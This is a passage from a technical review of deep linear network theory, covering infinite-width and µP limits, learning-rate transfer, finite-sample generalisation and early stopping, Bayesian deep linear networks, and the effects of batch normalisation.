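At γ0 = 1 the learning curve is almost the same as in the lazy limit. The hidden representations change, with their squared size along the target growing by 41 per cent, but the curve has no plateau. The S-shaped curve of the 2013 solution appears only when γ0 is large. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features without learning in steps, and a theorem about µP at γ0 = 1 does not necessarily apply to networks with the small starting weights that produce those steps.

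Bordelon and Pehlevan tested several theories against a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 100 samples at γ0 = 1. Neither the lazy approximation nor an expansion up to γ0² matched the measured loss curve, but the full theory did. For a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on 10 CIFAR-10 images, the predicted and measured inner products agreed almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above.

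Evaluating the theory takes a lot of computation. Its matrices have one row for every combination of a sample and a time step, so 100 samples and 100 steps require 10,000 rows, and the computing time grows as the cube of the number of rows. Bordelon and Pehlevan also acknowledge that their derivation is not fully rigorous and may fail if the number of samples or steps grows along with the width.

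### Depth divided by width

The width a network needs for these limits to describe it depends on its depth. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, calculate this for linear networks before training. Suppose all layers have width m and Gaussian weights of variance 1/m, and let q be the average squared signal in one layer. Given that signal, every unit in the next layer is Gaussian with variance q. The next layer's average squared signal is therefore q times the mean of m squared standard Gaussian numbers. This mean has expected value 1, and its square has expected value 1 + 2/m.

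The layers are independent, so these factors multiply. After ℓ layers, the average of q² exceeds the square of the average of q by a factor of

(1 + 2/m)^ℓ.

This factor is the relative fourth moment of the signal. It equals 1 if all random starts give the same q, as they do at infinite width.

| Depth | Width | Depth/width | Relative fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
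| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.2 |

The factor (1 + 2/m)^ℓ is close to e^(2ℓ/m), so it depends almost entirely on the ratio of depth to width. A network with a hundred layers of width 10,000 is close to the infinite-width limit, and its q varies by about 14 per cent between random initialisations. With a hundred layers of width 100, q still has an average of 1, but its standard deviation is 2.5. A few initialisations produce huge signals and most produce small ones, so few networks have a q near the average. Roberts and colleagues call such networks pretty useless in practice.

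The order of the limits matters for the same reason. The factor tends to 1 if the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, but grows without bound if the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width. A result about "wide and deep" networks has to specify which limit is taken first, or at what ratio the width and depth grow together.

In the lazy scaling, the change in the tangent kernel is also proportional to depth over width, so the amount of feature learning depends on this ratio. Roberts and colleagues therefore expect networks to work best when the ratio is small but not zero. Their argument assumes a scaling in which infinitely wide networks learn no features, so it does not apply to µP. The fluctuations also depend on the weights being Gaussian, since square orthogonal layers keep q constant at any width.

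### Learning rates across widths

Training a large network is expensive, so engineers would like to find the best learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a wide one. Yang and Hu observed that this tends to work under the µP scaling, although later experiments with large language models have given mixed results.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proves it for deep linear networks with one output and squared loss. Only the hidden m × m matrices train, while the first and last layers keep their random starting values. After one step of gradient descent, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η, because each trained matrix has changed by an amount proportional to η. Under µP, the coefficient of η^j shrinks at least as fast as m^(−(j−1)/2). At infinite width only the linear term is left, and the best learning rate is

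(n/k)·yᵀKy/‖Ky‖².

Here n is the number of samples, k the number of trained matrices, y the vector of targets, and K the matrix of inner products xᵢᵀxⱼ/d0 between samples. For a single sample with ‖x‖² = d0 and three trained matrices, the best rate is ⅓. At finite width m, the best rate differs from this limit by an amount of order 1/√m, which is a few per cent for a thousand units.

From the second step on, the higher powers of η no longer vanish and there is no such formula. Hayou still proves that the best learning rate converges to a positive value if the limiting loss has a unique minimum in η, but does not establish how quickly.

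Under standard initialisation, the last layer's weights have variance 1/m instead of 1/m², and the best learning rate tends to zero as the width m grows. Hayou trained linear networks with widths from 128 to 8,192 on 1,000 samples. The best learning rate for the first step shrank roughly as 1/m under standard initialisation and approached the predicted value under µP. The best learning rate also stabilised under µP in ReLU networks trained with Adam, which the proof does not cover.

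The fixed kernel derived above suggests that the best learning rate in the neural tangent scheme stays finite as the network widens. For a single sample, the first step changes the output by η times the error times k‖x‖²/d0, so the best rate tends to the same value as under µP. A best learning rate that stays constant as the network widens is therefore not proof of feature learning. Hayou claims instead that the best rate in the neural tangent scheme grows without limit, but argues for this only informally.

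*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) calculates how training proceeds over many steps. It assumes independent standard Gaussian inputs and a linear target with noise, and lets the width, the input dimension and the number of samples grow in proportion. Under µP, wider networks learned faster and the best learning rate stayed nearly the same. In the neural tangent scheme, wider networks could learn more slowly, and the best rate rose over the widths tested, though such a rise can still level off at larger widths. As γ0 falls, feature learning speeds up training less and less, until the network trains like linear regression.

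They also study how learning rates carry over to deeper networks with residual connections. Each hidden layer multiplies its signal by I + βW/√m, which increases the expected squared signal by a factor of 1 + β². If β = 1, a hundred such layers multiply it by about 10³⁰, and in their experiments the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude with depth. If β = 1.25/√L, where L is the depth, the total factor never exceeds 4.8, and the best learning rate hardly changed.

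Rich training can also change how fast the loss falls in the long run. For inputs whose variances follow a power law, a lazy network's loss falls as t^(−b), where a smaller b means a harder task. The 2025 theory predicts that very wide networks in the rich regime instead follow

t^(−2b/(1+b)) if b is below 1,

and that they gain nothing on easier tasks. At b = 0.5, reducing the loss a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as long in the lazy regime but only 1,000 times as long in the rich one. The predicted exponent is the same at every depth, though for such data the theory is only approximate. White inputs have no such range of variances, so this benefit of feature learning cannot appear in theories that assume them.

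### Features after a single step

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate exactly what an infinitely wide linear network learns in its first step. They describe each hidden layer by its feature kernel, the matrix of average products between the layer's signals for every pair of samples. Before training, this is the matrix K in every layer. After one step with learning rate η, it is

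K + (η²cℓ/n²)·KyyᵀK, with cℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ²

in hidden layer ℓ. The new term has rank one and points along Ky, a smoothed version of the targets. It is 385 times as strong in the tenth layer as in the first.

The sum of squares follows from how a large random matrix acts on random vectors. In the first hidden layer, the step adds one copy of the gradient signal. The next random matrix passes on this copy along with a new independent vector of equal size, and the second layer's own update adds another copy. The change in the second layer's signal is then two copies plus one new vector, with a total squared size of 2² + 1². The same process gives 3² + 2² + 1² in the third layer. Simulations with ten hidden layers, 30 inputs and 10 samples approached these values as the width increased.

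Bhandarkar and Hanin use the feature kernel for ridge regression to test whether the learned features help on new data. The resulting predictions are the original kernel's predictions multiplied by a single number, which is at least 1. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions to reduce the influence of noise, and the learned features partly undo this shrinkage. Without a ridge penalty, the number is exactly 1 and the features make no difference.

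The effect is noticeable only if η²cℓ is comparable to the input dimension. If that dimension is 5,000, η has to be about 71 for the first layer but only 3.6 for the tenth.

Whether undoing some of the shrinkage helps depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin assume Gaussian inputs with covariance I + ρμμᵀ, where μ is a spike as in the earlier example of non-white inputs, and fewer samples than dimensions. If A is the alignment between the spike and the target, v the variance of the noise in the targets and ψ = n/d0, the learned features can beat ridge regression at its best setting whenever

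(1 + ρψ)²/(ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − ψ)²) < A²/v < (1 + ρψ)³/(ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − ψ)³).

For a spike of size 10 and a fifth as many samples as dimensions, this range runs from 0.13 to 0.48. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the features may also help outside this range. If the inputs are white, or the spike is perpendicular to the target, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the new features never outperform a well-tuned ridge regression, however large the step.

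These results hold for one step, and for a separate regression on the features rather than the network's own output. They also assume that the width goes to infinity before the number of samples and the input dimension do, so they describe networks whose hidden layers have many more units than the data set has samples.

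## Infinitely many training samples

With infinitely many training samples, Σxx and Σyx equal their population values, which are averages over the whole data distribution. Training error then equals test error (the error on new data), and the network cannot overfit because the sample has no accidental patterns to learn.

*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* takes this limit by letting the number of samples n go to infinity while the number of input dimensions d0 stays fixed. A finite data set approximates this limit if n is much larger than d0, so a million samples are plenty for 30 input dimensions but too few for a million dimensions.

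Drawing fresh samples at every step also prevents overfitting. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, explain that each new sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true error. Most training instead reuses the same samples, which lets the network learn their peculiarities.

### How far a sample is from its population

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, their population covariance is the identity, and there are 400 samples in 100 dimensions. In the population these inputs are exactly white. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance nevertheless spread from about 0.25 to 2.25. The general limits are

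(1 ± √(d0/n))²,

which here is (1 ± ½)². They are the edges of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues when n and d0 are both large.

Along a direction chosen in advance, the sample variance is an average of 400 squared Gaussian numbers, so it is typically within about 7 per cent of 1. But the eigenvectors depend on the data. The largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which this sample happens to vary most, and there are many directions to choose from in 100 dimensions. The 400 × 100 data matrix stretches a fixed unit vector to a length of about √n = 20. Across all directions, this length ranges from about √n − √d0 = 10 to about √n + √d0 = 30. Squaring these two lengths and dividing by 400 gives approximate smallest and largest eigenvalues of 0.25 and 2.25.

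A single-layer model therefore learns some input directions nine times as fast as others, although the population has no preferred direction. The eigenvectors of the sample covariance are also random, so they generally differ from the input directions of the task's modes.

Whitening the sample makes the eigenvalues of the training inputs' covariance equal. But new inputs go through the same whitening matrix, and their covariance becomes the inverse of the sample covariance. In the example its eigenvalues run from 0.44 to 4, so the new inputs are no longer white. The training and new inputs are both close to white only if n is much larger than d0.

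### Test error over training time

Advani and Saxe calculate how a finite sample affects the test error of a single-layer model. A "teacher" with random Gaussian weights produces the targets, with added noise, and a "student" learns them by gradient flow on the squared error. Let the teacher's output have variance 1 and the noise variance v, let the student start from zero, and let λ1, λ2 and so on be the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. The expected test error at time t is then

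v + average over i of [e^(−2λᵢt/τ) + (d0v/(nλᵢ))(1 − e^(−λᵢt/τ))²].

The exponential on the left is the part of the teacher that the student has not yet learned, and the other term is the noise it has fitted. The fitted noise ends up proportional to 1/λᵢ, so it is largest in directions with small eigenvalues. These directions are also the slowest to learn, so stopping training early avoids fitting much of this noise.

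The table applies these formulas to 100 dimensions and v = 0.2. A model that always outputs zero has a test error of 1.2. The last column is for ridge regression with the best possible penalty. No other method has a lower average test error under these Gaussian assumptions.

| Samples | Eigenvalues of Σxx | Final training error | Final test error | Best ridge test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | half are 0, the rest 0.17 to 5.8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
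| 100 | 0 to 4 | 0 | no limit | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The final test error peaks when there are as many samples as parameters, which in this model is the number of input dimensions. Some eigenvalues are then positive but extremely small. The error is lower with 50 samples than with 100, because the additional zero eigenvalues cause no learning and the others are not close to zero. In the journal version of the work, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) conclude that making a network either smaller or larger can reduce overfitting.

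The best time to stop differs between directions. For eigenvalue λ it is about

(τ/λ) ln(1 + nλ/(d0v)).

With 400 samples, the optimal stopping time is 1.7τ for the largest eigenvalue and 7.2τ for the smallest, so no single stopping time is best for every eigenvalue. In the examples of Advani and Saxe, stopping at the best single time still came within 3 per cent of the best ridge regression. The optimal stopping time grows with the logarithm of n, so with infinite data there is never a reason to stop.

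Small starting weights lower the test error here, an advantage that cannot be seen in a population theory. With 50 samples, half of the input directions have no variance in the sample, so the student's weights along them never change. If those weights start as large as the teacher's, they add 0.5 to the test error.

Advani and Saxe compared the predicted training and test errors with simulations in 300 dimensions, running 20 simulations for each sample size of 150, 300 and 600. The predictions matched the simulations very closely throughout training.

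For deep linear networks with one output, they reduce the equations to a few unknowns without assuming that the modes share eigenvectors with Σxx. With two weight matrices, the first layer is approximately a column r of length one times a row w, and the second is a number c times rᵀ. Substituting these into the training equations gives

τ dw/dt = c(Σyx − cwΣxx)

τ dc/dt = (Σyx − cwΣxx)wᵀ.

The equation for w resembles the single-layer equation, with c setting a speed shared by all input directions. Small starting weights make c small, which produces the initial plateau, but directions with small eigenvalues still tend to be learned last. Simulations of the full equations from small random weights matched the reduced equations at several depths. A network that starts this way reaches the same final fit as a single layer that starts from zero, so the final errors in the table also apply to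 it.

### Noise that looks like a mode

Sampling error in Σyx remains even if the training inputs are exactly white. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) isolates this effect. The teacher is a linear map with a few modes, there are as many training inputs as input dimensions, all perpendicular to each other, and the outputs contain Gaussian noise. Σyx is then the teacher's matrix plus a matrix of random entries with variance 1/d0.

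The noise matrix has singular values of its own. If c is now the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and at most 1, they lie between 1 − √c and 1 + √c when both numbers are large. A teacher mode of strength s stands out from them only if s exceeds c^(1/4). Its strength in the training data is then

√((1 + s²)(c + s²))/s,

which is always larger than s. Its directions are also slightly wrong. The table measures this by the overlap, the inner product of the true and observed input directions times that of the output directions, ignoring signs. It assumes twice as many inputs as outputs and two weight matrices, with aligned modes that start from u = 10⁻⁶.

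| True strength | Strength in the training data | Overlap | Reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 2.3τ |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 3.1τ |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 4.1τ |
| 0.8 | hidden in the noise | 0 | never separately |
| Strongest noise | 1.71 | – | 4.2τ |
| Weakest noise | 0.29 | – | 21τ |

The network learns strong modes of the teacher before any noise. If the teacher has a single mode of strength 3, stopping at the right moment gives a test error 0.16 times that of a network that outputs zero. With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and at least 50 hidden units, training to the end fits all the noise and raises the error to about 5.6 times that baseline. A mode of strength 1 is technically detectable, but the network learns it at almost the same time as the strongest noise, so early stopping can hardly separate them.

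The staircase therefore protects against overfitting only if the signal is strong enough. Even then, gradient descent is not the best method. For a mode of strength 3, the lowest test error requires a learned strength of 2.75, but training keeps increasing it towards 3.25 while weaker modes are still growing. Lampinen and Ganguli propose computing the singular values of Σyx directly, discarding those within the range of the noise and shrinking each of the others to its best value. They prove that this does at least as well as early stopping.

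The simulations used networks with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, and teachers with one or three modes. The formulas closely matched training and test error for networks with aligned starting weights. Networks with random starting weights learned slightly later but reached almost the same lowest test error. With three hidden layers the delay was much longer, but the lowest test errors still agreed. Networks with leaky ReLUs went through similar stages but began overfitting earlier.

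### Samples and hidden units growing together

The eigenvalue spread shows that the order of limits matters. It disappears if n goes to infinity at fixed d0, but stays at 0.25 to 2.25 if n and d0 grow together at four samples per dimension.

The order in which width and depth are taken to infinity matters even before training. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) shows that when the two grow in proportion, the output of a random linear network converges in distribution to a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one.

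Much of the theory of such joint limits with training data comes from Bayesian neural networks. Theorists start with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, keep only the weights that fit the training data exactly, and study what the remaining networks predict. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Li and Sompolinsky, 2020) solves this problem when the number of samples, the hidden width and the input dimension grow in proportion.

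With one output and fewer samples than input dimensions, the data determine the end-to-end vector only in the directions that the training inputs span, so the vectors of all the remaining networks are the same in those directions. In the other directions, the vectors average to zero, so the average prediction is that of the smallest vector that fits the data. Width and depth affect only how much the predictions vary around this average.

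In a single-layer model, the data say nothing about the unseen part of the vector. In a deeper network, both parts pass through the same hidden layers, so their sizes are related. If a small vector is enough to fit the data, the unseen part is probably small too. Let g be the squared size of the targets relative to what the starting distribution leads one to expect, H the number of hidden layers and m their width. When the starting weights preserve the average squared signal, training multiplies the variance of the predictions by F = u^H, where u solves

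1 − u = (n/m)(1 − g/u^H).

The table gives F for g = ¼, meaning targets half as large as expected.

| Samples per hidden unit, n/m | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (width to infinity first) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

In the infinite-width row, the targets have no effect on the variance. As n/m grows, F approaches g, and in that limit the network's uncertainty fully adjusts to the size of the targets. Wider networks have a larger average test error in this example because their predictions vary more. If g were above 1, they would have a smaller one.

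One layer with 0.1 samples per unit and ten layers with 0.01 both give 0.93. This is no coincidence. For many layers, 1 − u is approximately −(ln F)/H, and the equation becomes

−ln F = (Hn/m)(1 − g/F).

The number of hidden layers H, the number of samples n and the width m now appear only in the combination Hn/m. In *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) call this the effective posterior depth and prove that it alone controls the effect of the architecture when depth and sample size are large but the width is much larger than both. For example, a network with ten hidden layers of width 10,000 and 1,000 samples has an effective posterior depth of 1, as does one with a hundred such layers and 100 samples. Roughly, a product of H random layers of width m preserves only about m/H dimensions, and Hn/m is the ratio of the number of samples to this number of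 dimensions.

Hanin and Zlokapa also derive exact formulas for finite networks with one output, at any depth, width and number of samples up to the input dimension. They show that the limits do not commute. Sending the width to infinity first gives F = 1, while sending the depth, width and number of samples to infinity together gives F = g. Very deep networks therefore have the variance that makes the training data most probable, even if the size of the starting weights is not tuned to the data.

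Li and Sompolinsky find that, even with hidden layers, test error peaks when the number of training samples equals the number of input dimensions, regardless of the number of weights. With more samples, the deep network makes exactly the same predictions as a single layer.

These results describe a distribution over trained weights, not the path or end point of gradient descent. Gradient descent from very small weights ends at the smallest vector that fits the data, which is the Bayesian average. Its end points have almost no spread around that average, so the values of F do not apply to them.

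According to *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026), later work extended the combination of depth, samples and width to linear networks with convolutional layers and to "shaped" nonlinear networks, whose activation functions become closer to linear as depth increases. For ordinary nonlinear networks, *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an approximate theory in which width, input dimension and number of samples grow in proportion. The infinite-width limit requires a network to be wide compared with its number of training samples, and the paper argues that real networks typically are not.

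### Gradient descent in a joint limit

In their 2025 theory, Bordelon and Pehlevan study gradient descent from random starting weights on samples that are not exactly white. They divide the test error into a bias, a variance due to limited width and a variance due to limited data. Averaging many networks trained from different starting weights on different samples would remove both variances but not the bias. The bias also depends on the width and the amount of data, so averaging does not recover the population theory.

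They compare training on a fixed data set with training on fresh batches. Both approach gradient descent on the population loss, but only when the data set or the batch is much larger than the input dimension. So although fresh data prevent overfitting, a training step can still differ from a step on the population loss. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) gives an introduction to these methods and applies them to the training and test loss of deep linear networks.

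Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, let the input, hidden and output dimensions of a two-layer network grow together, so the number of modes grows too. They assume whitened training inputs and λ-balanced starting weights, with the second layer at zero and the first a random matrix with perpendicular rows of squared length 2ρ. For small ρ, the network's directions settle before the loss falls, which is the silent alignment that Atanasov and colleagues found for a single output. A mode of strength s then appears after about

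(τ/2s) ln(1/ρ),

provided the hidden layer is wide enough to include it. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, this is 4.6τ for strength 2 and 9.2τ for strength 1.

With a few modes, these times produce the familiar staircase in the loss. In the limit, the strengths fill a continuous range and the steps merge into a smooth decline, although the network still learns stronger modes first. A loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the network learns one mode after another. Simulations with 500 input dimensions followed the predicted curves closely. Like the 2013 solution, the theory describes only how a network fits its data set.

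## Leaving out batch normalisation

The theories so far leave out batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced to speed up the training of image classifiers.

### One formula, two modes

Let z be the value of a hidden unit for one example. Batch normalisation replaces it with

g·(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + h,

where μ and v are the mean and variance of the unit's values. The numbers g and h are trained along with the weights and usually start at 1 and 0, and ε is a small constant, around 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero.

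During training, μ and v come from the current batch, so the result for one example depends on the others. Suppose a unit has the values 1, 2 and 3 on a batch of three. With g = 1 and h = 0, they become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third value changes to 9, the first becomes −0.84, although its own input has not changed. The map is also nonlinear. Doubling every input doubles z, μ and √v, so the result stays the same, whereas a linear map would double it.

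After training, Ioffe and Szegedy want each output to depend only on its own input, so they freeze μ and v at averages over many training batches. What remains is multiplication by one constant and addition of another. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) writes the multiplication for a whole layer as a diagonal matrix D. A finished network with two weight matrices and no activation functions therefore computes

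W2DW1x + constant,

which is a linear map apart from the constant.

Even in training mode, the nonlinearity is limited. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that μ and v are fixed within a given batch, so every example goes through the same affine map (a linear map plus a constant), which changes only when the batch does. For example, on a batch containing all four inputs of the product task, a normalised linear network still cannot achieve a loss below ½.

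### A plateau that disappears

The smallest normalised network has one weight per layer:

y = b·BN(ax).

Let the inputs have mean zero and variance one, keep g = 1 and h = 0, and ignore ε. The standard deviation of ax is |a|, so BN(ax) is x if a is positive and −x if a is negative. Normalisation has removed the size of a. The gradient for a is zero, and for positive a the other weight obeys

τ db/dt = s − b.

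This is the equation of a single-layer model. The factor multiplying the error is 1 from the beginning, whereas in a plain network it is the small weight a.

| Network | Strength 2 reaches half | Strength 1 reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, ab = 10⁻⁶ | 3.6τ | 6.9τ |
| Normalised, only b trains | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |
| Normalised, b and g train, g starts at 1 | 0.48τ | 0.60τ |

When only b is trained, the plateau and the order of learning both disappear. Adding more normalised layers with one weight each would not change this, because each one outputs x or −x.

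The last row shows what happens when g trains too. The network then computes bgx, which is again a product of two weights, and b² − g² stays constant. It follows the same equation as λ-balanced weights with λ = 1 or −1. The plateau disappears partly because g starts at 1 by convention, and the whole plateau would return if g started at 0.001.

The constant ε makes little difference here. With a = b = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the normalised unit starts at 30 per cent of its full size, but a grows so quickly that the mode of strength 1 still reaches half of its final value at about 0.70τ.

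### Several inputs

With more than one input, normalisation removes the length of a unit's weight vector but not its direction, which the network still has to learn. Cai, Li and Shen (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Batch Normalization on Gradient Descent*, study the model y = b·BN(wᵀx), where w is a vector of weights. On white inputs, let s be the strength of the single mode and c the cosine of the angle between w and the mode's input direction. Under gradient flow their model becomes

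τ db/dt = sc − b

τ dc/dt = sb(1 − c²)/‖w‖²,

and the length ‖w‖ stays constant. The mode's strength in the network is bc. The next table starts from b = 0 and c = 0.1, a typical size for a random direction in 100 dimensions, with s = 1.

| Length of w | Mode reaches half |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.70τ |
| 0.1 | 0.9τ |
| 1 | 4.7τ |
| 10 | 230τ |

The scalar result carries over if w is short, because w then turns towards the target almost at once. If w is long, learning starts slowly again, though the delay now comes from large weights instead of the small weights that cause it in a plain network. Stronger modes are also learned first again. At length 10, the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s², so a mode of strength 2 takes about a quarter as long as a mode of strength 1.

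In the 2013 solution, the matrix R that assigns modes to hidden directions could be any matrix with orthonormal columns. Batch normalisation treats each hidden unit separately, so with several modes the dynamics depend on R. If every unit carries one mode, each mode follows the scalar solution. But if two units share two modes equally, the variance of each unit is (a1² + a2²)/2, and any growth in a1 reduces the normalised size of the second mode. Whitened inputs and aligned weights are then no longer enough to separate the modes.

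### Weights that only turn

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights w by a positive number does not change the unit's normalised output (again ignoring ε). This scale invariance has several consequences that hold for any data and any loss.

Write the loss as a function ℓ(w). Since ℓ(cw) = ℓ(w) for every positive c, differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

wᵀ∇ℓ(w) = 0.

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so gradient flow moves w around a sphere and never changes its length. A finite step leaves the sphere along a tangent. By Pythagoras' theorem,

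‖w − η∇ℓ‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇ℓ‖²,

so every step with a nonzero gradient makes w longer.

Differentiating the same identity with respect to w shows that the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. A longer weight vector therefore has a smaller gradient, and a step of a given size also turns it through a smaller angle, so the effective step size is η/‖w‖². Suppose w starts at length 1, η is 0.1, and the gradient at w/‖w‖ always has length 1. After 10,000 steps ‖w‖² is about 14, and the effective step size has fallen from 0.1 to 0.007. The growth of ‖w‖ corrects an excessive learning rate even faster. With η = 100, the first step raises ‖w‖² to 10,001 and the effective step size drops to 0.01.

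*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives such results from a general link between symmetries of the loss and quantities that gradient flow conserves. In a plain linear network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Gradient flow therefore conserves the difference between their squared lengths, which is part of the usual balance between layers. With batch normalisation, scaling the incoming weights alone leaves the loss unchanged, so their squared length is conserved instead of the difference. In the scalar network with g fixed, the layers start exactly balanced, with a and b both at 0.001, but a stays there while b grows to 1, so b² − a² ends near 1. Theorems that rely on conserved balance, including the alignment result of Ji and Telgarsky, therefore do not carry over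 directly. If g and h are also trained, a new balance appears between them and the outgoing weights.

Weight decay also counteracts the growth in w caused by finite steps, but it cannot simplify the function by shrinking w, because the length of w has no effect on the output. If γ is the strength of the weight decay, Kunin and colleagues find that the growth and the decay cancel when w turns by about √(2ηγ) radians per step, which is 0.26 degrees for η = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁴. (Noise in the gradients adds a correction.) They tested their equation for ‖w‖² on VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained with batch normalisation on small photographs. Using the gradient sizes measured during training, the equation matched the observed lengths almost perfectly. It is one of the few exact results in the theory of training that do not assume linear units or white inputs, though it describes only the lengths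 of the weight vectors and not what the network learns.

### Convergence without a small learning rate

The convergence theorem for plain deep linear networks by Arora, Golowich and colleagues requires an extremely small learning rate. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) shows that gradient descent can use a fixed rate, such as 0.3, for scale-invariant weights. After T steps, it reaches a gradient of order T^(−1/2), which matches the best general bound for a well-tuned rate. With noisy gradients, the order is T^(−1/4). This second theorem guarantees only a small gradient, so training could still end at a saddle point.

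For the model y = b·BN(wᵀx) with squared loss and any input covariance of full rank, Cai and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges for every learning rate of w, as long as the rate for b is at most 1. The loss has saddles where b = 0 and wᵀx is uncorrelated with the target, but if the rate for b is exactly 1, almost every starting point leads to a global minimum. The proof shows that if w grew without limit, the effective step size would eventually be small enough for convergence, and w would then stop growing.

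They also show that normalisation can speed up the last part of training. Plain gradient descent on inputs with variances 4 and 1 can at best multiply the error by 0.6 at each step, because no step size suits both directions. With normalisation, the curvature that limits w is that of

Σxx − Σxxββᵀ Σxx/(βᵀΣxxβ),

where β is the best linear fit. This matrix ignores changes in the length of w, so one of its eigenvalues is zero. With two inputs only one nonzero eigenvalue is left, and a single step size can suit it perfectly. With many inputs the gain is usually smaller.

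Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, compare gradient descent with and without batch normalisation on the same least-squares problem, but choose the best b for every w and adapt the step size during training. The normalised loss is not convex, yet the gap between it and its minimum shrinks by a factor of (1 − λmin/λmax)² per step, where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σxx. Plain gradient descent has a rate of the same order, so normalisation makes little difference to the speed of convergence here.

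The gain is larger for classification losses. Kohler and colleagues assume that the label times the input is Gaussian. Every stationary point then lies along the least-squares direction, whatever the loss. A method that learns direction and length separately can therefore find the direction exponentially fast, while the general guarantee for plain gradient descent is a slower rate. This advantage depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption.

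Experiments support the claim about learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate of an image classifier fivefold and made several smaller changes. With batch normalisation, the classifier reached its original accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps, but the same increase without normalisation made the weights overflow. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) concludes from its own experiments that larger learning rates are the main reason normalised networks train faster and generalise better.

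Convergence does not determine which solution training finds when several fit the data. With batch normalisation, scale invariance removes one benefit of small starting weights. An example is a single normalised unit with weight vector w, 100 inputs, noise-free linear targets, and training inputs that average to zero and span only 50 dimensions. The gradient never changes the part of w outside that span, and gradient flow also preserves the length of w, so a random w keeps half of its squared length outside the span, however small it was at the start. When the unit fits the data, its error on new white inputs is about as large as that of a model that always outputs zero. A plain linear network with tiny starting weights has half that error. Finite steps reduce the harm because they lengthen w only inside the span.

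### Keeping examples apart in deep networks

In a deep network of random layers, batch normalisation also changes what reaches the last layer. Without it, the network is a product of many random matrices, which stretches one direction more than all others. For Gaussian matrices of width 32, the ratio between the product's two largest singular values grows by about 1.6 per cent per layer, reaching around ten million after 1,000 layers. All examples then end up almost on the same line, so the matrix of their hidden values effectively has rank one.

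In *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) prove that batch normalisation prevents rank collapse in linear networks. At width m, the rank of the hidden values stays at least of order √m at any depth. Without normalisation, the rescaled hidden values converge to rank one for Gaussian weights, even with residual connections of fixed strength.

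The theorem requires that the inputs have full rank, that the starting weights be independent, bounded and symmetric around zero, and that each layer make only a small random change to its input. The normalisation does not subtract the mean. The proof also assumes that the distribution of hidden values settles to a unique limit as depth increases. Under these conditions, the rank is at least √((1 − α)m), where m is the width and α is a constant proved to be below 1. In simulations α was below 0.9 for widths above 10, but no proof rules out that it approaches 1 as the width grows. With α = 0.9, a width of 1,024 guarantees a rank of about 10. In simulations with a million layers, the rank also grew in proportion to √m when the layers made large changes, so the result seems to hold beyond the conditions of the proof.

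Daneshmand and colleagues changed the rank of hidden layers directly to test whether it matters for training. They gave plain ReLU networks a short pre-training phase that raised the rank, and the deepest of these networks then trained faster than networks with batch normalisation. They also lowered the rank in normalised networks by making all the starting weights positive, and two standard image classifiers could then no longer fit CIFAR-10. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation between rank and accuracy, although the positive weights may also have caused other problems.

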